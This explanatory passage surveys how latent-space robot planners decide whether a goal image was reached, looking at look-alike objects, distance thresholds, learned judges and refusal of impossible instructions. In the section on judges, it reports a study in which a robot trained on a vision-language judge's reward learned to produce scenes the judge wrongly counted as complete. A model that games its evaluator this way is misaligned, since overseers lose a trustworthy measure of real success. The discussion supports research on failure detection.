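The average may not be the embedding of any real scene. Suppose a network has to produce a goal for "a mug on the shelf" and has seen red and blue mugs equally often. In an invented two-number embedding, the red mug on the shelf is at (2, 0), the blue mug on the shelf is at (−2, 0), and the empty shelf is at (0, 1). The average of the two mug embeddings is (0, 0), which has a squared distance of 4 from either mug but only 1 from the empty shelf. The planner would therefore leave the shelf empty even if both mugs were within reach.

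Averaging doesn't have this effect if the arm's pose and the mug's position affect separate parts of the embedding. In that case, averaging over arm poses adds a similar distance to every outcome with the mug in place. The planner can't reach a distance of zero, but it still does best by moving the mug to the right position.

Oberweger and colleagues reduced the ambiguity by giving the network the current embedding as well as the target position. The network then averages only over scenes that could follow from the present one. They tested this with two point-cloud planners, one based on LeWM and the other on a related model, Delta-JEPA. In three of the four tasks, the target fixed the position of everything that moved, and adding the current embedding made little difference. On the cube task, where the target did not fix the arm's position, adding it raised the Delta-JEPA planner's success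 rate from 72.0% to 82.4%. The same planner reached 84.2% when given a scan of the real goal scene. The LeWM planner's success rate rose only from 65.2% to 66.0%.

The drop without the current embedding fits the averaging explanation, but Oberweger and colleagues did not measure whether the predicted goals were far from every real scene. They also tried a network that generates one possible embedding instead of an average. With this network, the Delta-JEPA version succeeded 83.2% of the time when it had the current embedding and 78.8% when it didn't, so averaging may not explain the whole drop. A single generated goal can also include an arm pose that doesn't suit the present scene.

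## Telling a reached goal from a look-alike

A latent planner always returns its best available plan, so a separate test is needed to determine whether the goal was possible and whether the final scene satisfies it. The simplest test uses the residual distance, the latent distance to the goal that remains at the best outcome the agent can reach. If this distance is below a threshold, the agent declares the goal reached. Otherwise it reports a failure.

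### A threshold on residual distance

A threshold works only if true successes fall below it and look-alikes fall above it. Suppose the goal photograph shows the red mug in daylight, and switching on a lamp adds 6 to every scene's distance. The other numbers are also invented.

| Final scene | Distance in daylight | Distance under the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| The right red mug on the coaster | 0.5 | 6.5 |
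| Another red mug of the same model | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Blue mug on the coaster | 5 | 11 |
| Coaster empty | 9 | 15 |

A threshold of 4 separates the right mug from the blue one in daylight, but under the lamp it rejects every scene. Raising it to 7 lets the right mug pass under the lamp, but also lets the blue mug pass in daylight. No single threshold works in both kinds of light, because the right mug under the lamp is farther from the goal image than the blue mug in daylight. The lamp doesn't change which outcome the planner would choose, just as the new tablecloth didn't in the earlier example.

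Measuring how much the distance has dropped since the start would cancel out the lamp's effect. If the coaster starts empty, placing the right mug lowers the distance by 8.5 under either light, while placing the blue mug lowers it by 4. Requiring a drop of at least 6 would accept the right mug and reject the blue one, but it would also accept the other red mug. The drop is also a poor test when other things are out of place. In the earlier chopping board example, moving the board back removed 91% of the distance and left the coaster empty.

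The earlier tests with Reacher's shifted floor and the bronze statues suggest that distances can overlap like this in practice. *SAFECAST* (2026), a method for detecting robot failures, includes tests that change the lighting or tabletop texture but keep the instruction, layout and definition of success the same. The same tests could be used on a residual-distance threshold.

Calibrating an alarm threshold on successful runs can limit false alarms, but not missed failures. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses the scores of successful runs to set a threshold that at most a chosen share of future successes will trigger. This limit holds only under the same conditions as the calibration runs. Applied to residual distance, the method would limit how often the agent rejects the right mug in familiar light, but not how often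 it accepts the wrong one.

A latent-distance threshold set for one model also can't be reused for another. *Joint World Action Models through Differentiable Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports the final latent distance alongside the success rate for several planning methods. The lowest average distance was 9.3 on Push-T and 92.9 on Reacher, each with its own world model. The paper uses success in the environment as its main measure.

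### Checking the prediction or the result

The agent could apply the threshold to the predicted outcome before it moves, but the prediction may be too favourable. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *World Models Dream of Success* with a real Franka arm that had to pick up a cup and put it down. They gave a world model action sequences that had failed on the robot, had it predict the resulting images, and measured whether each prediction was closer to a picture of the successful outcome or of the failure.

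A model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations placed 27 of 30 failures closer to success. Xu and colleagues then altered the actions in successful demonstrations, ran the altered versions to see which failed, and added the results to the training data. This cut the number to 10 for one model and 12 for another.

Their simulated tests also show that a low rate of accepted failures can mislead, because a check that rejects nearly everything will also reject nearly every look-alike. On one set of tasks, the repaired model's predicted value exceeded the threshold in only 2.5% of failures, but it also fell short of it in 99.4% of successes.

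The lowest predicted distance does not reliably indicate success either. Zhang and Li found that after a planner's full search, the top-scored candidate and a randomly chosen one succeeded at similar rates. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) treats latent distance as a justified planning objective only when a lower distance means a higher probability of reaching the goal. Using an image taken after the attempt removes the prediction error, but the encoder may still miss differences between that image and the goal.

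### What TaKSIE's rule accepts

TaKSIE, a robot system from 2024, shows how a similarity threshold works in practice. Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Incorporating Task Progress Knowledge for Subgoal Generation in Robotic Manipulation*, gave the robot written instructions. An image generator drew the next intermediate goal, and a policy trained on demonstrations pursued it. The system moved on to a new image when either of two conditions held:

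- The cosine similarity between the current scene and the generated image reached 0.96.
- The robot had spent 20 steps on that image.

A cosine similarity of 0.96 allows an angle of about 16 degrees between the two embeddings. If both have length 1, the squared distance between them is

2 × (1 − 0.96) = 0.08

The first condition accepts any scene within that angle, whatever objects it contains. Its encoder learned from video to place frames close together if they occur at nearby times. A blue mug on the coaster might well pass as the same stage of the task as a red mug, but Kang and Kuo did not test object swaps.

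Any scene, even an empty coaster, meets the second condition. This makes sense for an intermediate goal, because the generated image may be blurred or impossible to reach, and a new one generated from the current scene gives the robot another chance. When Kang and Kuo removed the evaluator and generated new images at fixed intervals, the average number of tasks completed in a row fell only from 3.18 to 3.04 out of five.

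Reaching the time limit becomes a problem if the software records it as success, or if the next goal builds on a mistake. Suppose the robot has picked up the blue mug by the time the 20 steps run out. The generator starts from the current image, so it may draw the blue mug on the coaster as the next goal. The wrong mug would then match the goal image.

*SuperNav* (2026), a system for robots that navigate to a place shown in a reference image, reports running out of its movement budget separately from a confirmed stop. To confirm a stop, the model must normally keep predicting arrival over several moves, and one prediction below the threshold resets the count. This filters out brief errors, but it would not filter out a look-alike such as a blue mug, which would be just as convincing in every frame.

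### Checking that the objects are there

Before acting, an agent could list the objects in the goal image and look for each one in the scene. This would reveal that the red mug was missing before the planner substituted another object for it. Zhou and colleagues found that this step was missing in their salad dressing test. Image-understanding researchers had already worked on the problem. *See Say and Segment* (2024) describes earlier systems in which a separate classifier decided whether a named object was in the picture before another network outlined it.

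Requiring every object to be present can be too strict. If a goal photograph shows twelve objects and the detector overlooks each one 2% of the time, independently of the others, it will report something missing in about 22% of scenes where everything is there (1 − 0.98¹²). Some objects, such as a spoon beside the mug, may also be missing without affecting whether the goal was reached. The check works better if somebody marks the objects that matter.

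An object missing from the current view may also still be in the room. In *VLN-NF* (2026), a test for navigating agents, some instructions refer to an object that isn't in the named area. The agent has to explore before it answers NOT-FOUND, because it can't tell from one view that the object is absent. For the red mug, this might mean looking behind the cereal box and in the cupboard before giving up.

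Finding the object doesn't make the goal feasible, since the mug may be behind glass. A reachability estimate, such as the one Li and colleagues trained, would have to account for that case.

The presence check also depends on what counts as the same object. *Learning Category-level Last-meter Navigation from RGB Demonstrations of a Single-instance* (2025) describes a robot that approaches an object while software compares the object's outline in the current picture with the outline in the goal image. The robot stops when the overlap divided by the combined area exceeds 0.6 and the two centres are less than 25 pixels apart horizontally. These numbers measure where the object is and how large it looks. The method is meant to work on other members of the same category, so a different mug would pass by design.

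### Following the intended object

If the cupboard holds two identical red mugs and only one belongs to the user, the agent can't tell from a final picture which one is on the coaster. It could instead keep track of where each mug has been. It would identify the right mug at the start, follow it through the attempt, and accept the result only if that mug ended up on the coaster.

*ReViP* (2026) includes simulated tests that show why the agent has to keep tracking the object. In one, the cheese and the butter swap places after the robot has begun to move, but the instruction stays the same. In another, the object falls during the task. An agent that identified the object only at the start could continue with the wrong one or with an empty gripper.

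Tracking catches some look-alikes that a good encoder would miss, but it can also fail. If the agent mistakes the blue mug for the red one at the start, it may track the blue mug perfectly all the way to the coaster. It can also lose sight of the right mug behind the arm and then resume tracking a different one. Extra cameras would help with the second problem.

Checking only the final position takes less work. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) starts from simulated attempts already labelled as successes and tries to find the ones that actually failed. One detector uses only the movements of the robot's joints. The other uses the object's horizontal position, vertical position and area in pixels in the final picture. The program finds the object by its colour, so a red bowl of similar apparent size in the right place would produce nearly the same values as the red mug.

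### Asking another model to judge

A separate model can act as a judge and check from the result whether the task is complete. Suppose the planner's own threshold accepts 40% of look-alikes and the judge accepts 30%. Only 12% pass both checks if their errors are independent, but as many as 30% may pass if both tend to accept the same look-alikes. A judge whose encoder has the same weaknesses as the planner's therefore adds less protection than its own accuracy suggests.

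Vision-language models are convenient for checking success because they accept a written description of the goal, but they can produce many false positives. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, used one as the only source of reward for a simulated arm that had to fit a nut onto a peg. The predicted reward rose during training, while true success stayed at zero. The robot had learned to produce scenes in which the model wrongly classified the task as complete.

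Gumbsch and colleagues measured the errors on a second task, moving a can, using clips cut from three expert demonstrations. The model classified all of the completed clips as successes, but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones. The robot was handling the right can in those unfinished clips, so the errors show premature approval rather than object substitution.

They reduced the errors by rewriting the judge's instruction. A second model proposed new wording after seeing examples of mistakes, and the program kept the wording if it raised

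(share of failures rejected) + 0.01 × (share of successes accepted)

The small weight gives priority to avoiding false positives. On the can task, the final instruction cut false positives from 26.1% to zero, but it also lowered the share of successes recognised from 100% to 68.8%. These figures come from the same demonstrations that guided the rewriting. The new instructions improved later training on several tasks, including putting a lid on a pot with a real robot arm.

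Some of the best-scoring instructions misdescribed the scene. One called a blue stick red, apparently because that wording matched how the model perceived it. A judge tuned this way may be good at recognising completion but poor at telling a red mug from a blue one.

The wording can also explicitly permit substitution. For pick-up tasks, *VLA^2* (2025) prompts its verifier to check whether the named object "or anything else" has been grasped and lifted. A judge that applies this test correctly should answer yes when the robot has lifted the blue mug.

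Training a judge on failures that resemble success can make it stricter. Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, trained a separate success classifier for each of four assembly tasks, with about 1,500 images of success and 3,000 of failure. They deliberately included near misses, such as a memory module only partly inserted or touching the wrong slot. A scene counted as a success only when the classifier's output exceeded 0.85. For the mug task, the equivalent training images would show other mugs on the coaster.

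Gumbsch and colleagues trained their robot on the judge's verdicts, so the judge's mistakes shaped what the robot learned. A judge that sees only the finished result doesn't shape the search in this way, which is a reason to keep the final judge out of the planner's objective. The check before training similarly compares a reward model with separate labels.

### Robots that refuse impossible requests

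Researchers have tested refusal mainly with written instructions. *Do What?* (Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) introduced Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA), a vision-language-action model that can accept, question or refuse an instruction in words before it moves. Its training data mixed ordinary instructions with ones that named absent objects.

IVA was tested on nine simulated tasks, with 25 episodes each. Each episode had an ordinary instruction and an impossible one. Some of the impossible instructions named a plausible object that wasn't there, such as a safe when the scene contained a jar. IVA was supposed to reply that it saw no safe and ask whether the person meant the jar. Others were absurd, such as opening an elephant, and called for a plain refusal.

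IVA detected all the plausible but impossible instructions. For the absurd ones, the paper's text gives a detection rate of 97.78%, although its task-by-task results average 95.6%. The model IVA was built on detected none, but it had not been trained on examples of impossible instructions. The paper reports a 97.56% improvement in detection, while the abstract in the conference's online record reports 58.89%, so the individual results are a better guide than the overall improvement figure.

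Learning to refuse did not clearly lower overall success on feasible tasks. IVA completed 42.7% of them and the original model 38.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. Success fell from 40% to 32% on both opening a drawer and turning a tap, and from 40% to 28% on putting money in a safe. With 25 episodes per task, each drop is only two or three episodes. The test could easily have missed a moderate drop in success. Hsieh and colleagues do not report separately how often IVA refused a feasible instruction.

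The IVA paper introduces the problem with a request for a red mug that isn't on the table, but in the tests it describes, the absent object is a different kind of object from the one present. Telling a safe from a jar is much easier than telling two mugs apart. IVA also processes the scene with CLIP, which often accepted the wrong statue in the earlier test.

In a larger test, general-purpose models often failed to refuse instructions that a robot should not carry out. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,250 images from robotics and first-person video datasets with 6,069 such instructions. Some named missing objects, while others were physically impossible, contradictory or too vague. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for planning robot tasks, declined 16.5%.

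Better prompting raised the second figure to 93.6%. But all 6,069 instructions should be refused, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The scene descriptions came from another vision-language model, whose mistakes could make some labels wrong. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that move a simulated arm. It compares the usual instruction format with a prompt that tells the model to check the premises first and not to act if it finds a conflict.

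None of these tests uses a goal image. An agent given a photograph would first have to work out which objects the person cares about, then check whether any of them is missing.

### When a substitute is welcome

Refusing can also be the wrong response. If the red mug is in the dishwasher, a guest who wants coffee will probably accept the blue one, so a robot that stops is needlessly strict. Yeke and colleagues have a category for requests that depend on personal preference, such as handing over someone's favourite drink. Similarly, a goal photograph often doesn't show whether the person cares about the mug's colour.

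The choice depends on how likely the person is to welcome the substitute and what happens if they don't. Let p be the chance that the substitute is welcome, v its value if it is, c the harm if it isn't, and q the cost of asking. If stopping is worth zero, then

value of substituting without asking = pv − (1 − p)c

value of asking first = pv − q

The table uses invented numbers, with v = 10 throughout.

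| Situation | p | c | q | Substitute without asking | Ask first | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guest wants coffee | 0.98 | 5 | 1 | 9.7 | 8.8 | 0 |
| The owner may want their own mug | 0.30 | 5 | 1 | −0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| The same owner is asleep | 0.30 | 5 | 6 | −0.5 | −3 | 0 |
| A similar-looking medicine bottle | 0.98 | 1,000 | 1 | −10.2 | 8.8 | 0 |

The best choice is to use a substitute for the guest, ask the owner, and stop if the owner is asleep. With the medicine, asking is best because a mistake could do far more harm, even though the substitute is as likely to be right as the guest's mug.

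A system can't make this choice from latent distance, because the distance doesn't depend on who wants the mug. IVA's question about the jar is a better example to follow in uncertain cases, because it offers the nearest alternative and lets the person decide.

The robot should report a substitution even when the owner would welcome it. Otherwise the owner may not find out that the red mug is missing or that the robot has moved the blue one from its place by the kettle. *HODAgent* (2026), a system for humanoid robots, has a final reviewer that can accept a task, report a blockage or set one more goal. A fourth verdict, "completed with a different object", would give the owner a chance to reject the substitute.
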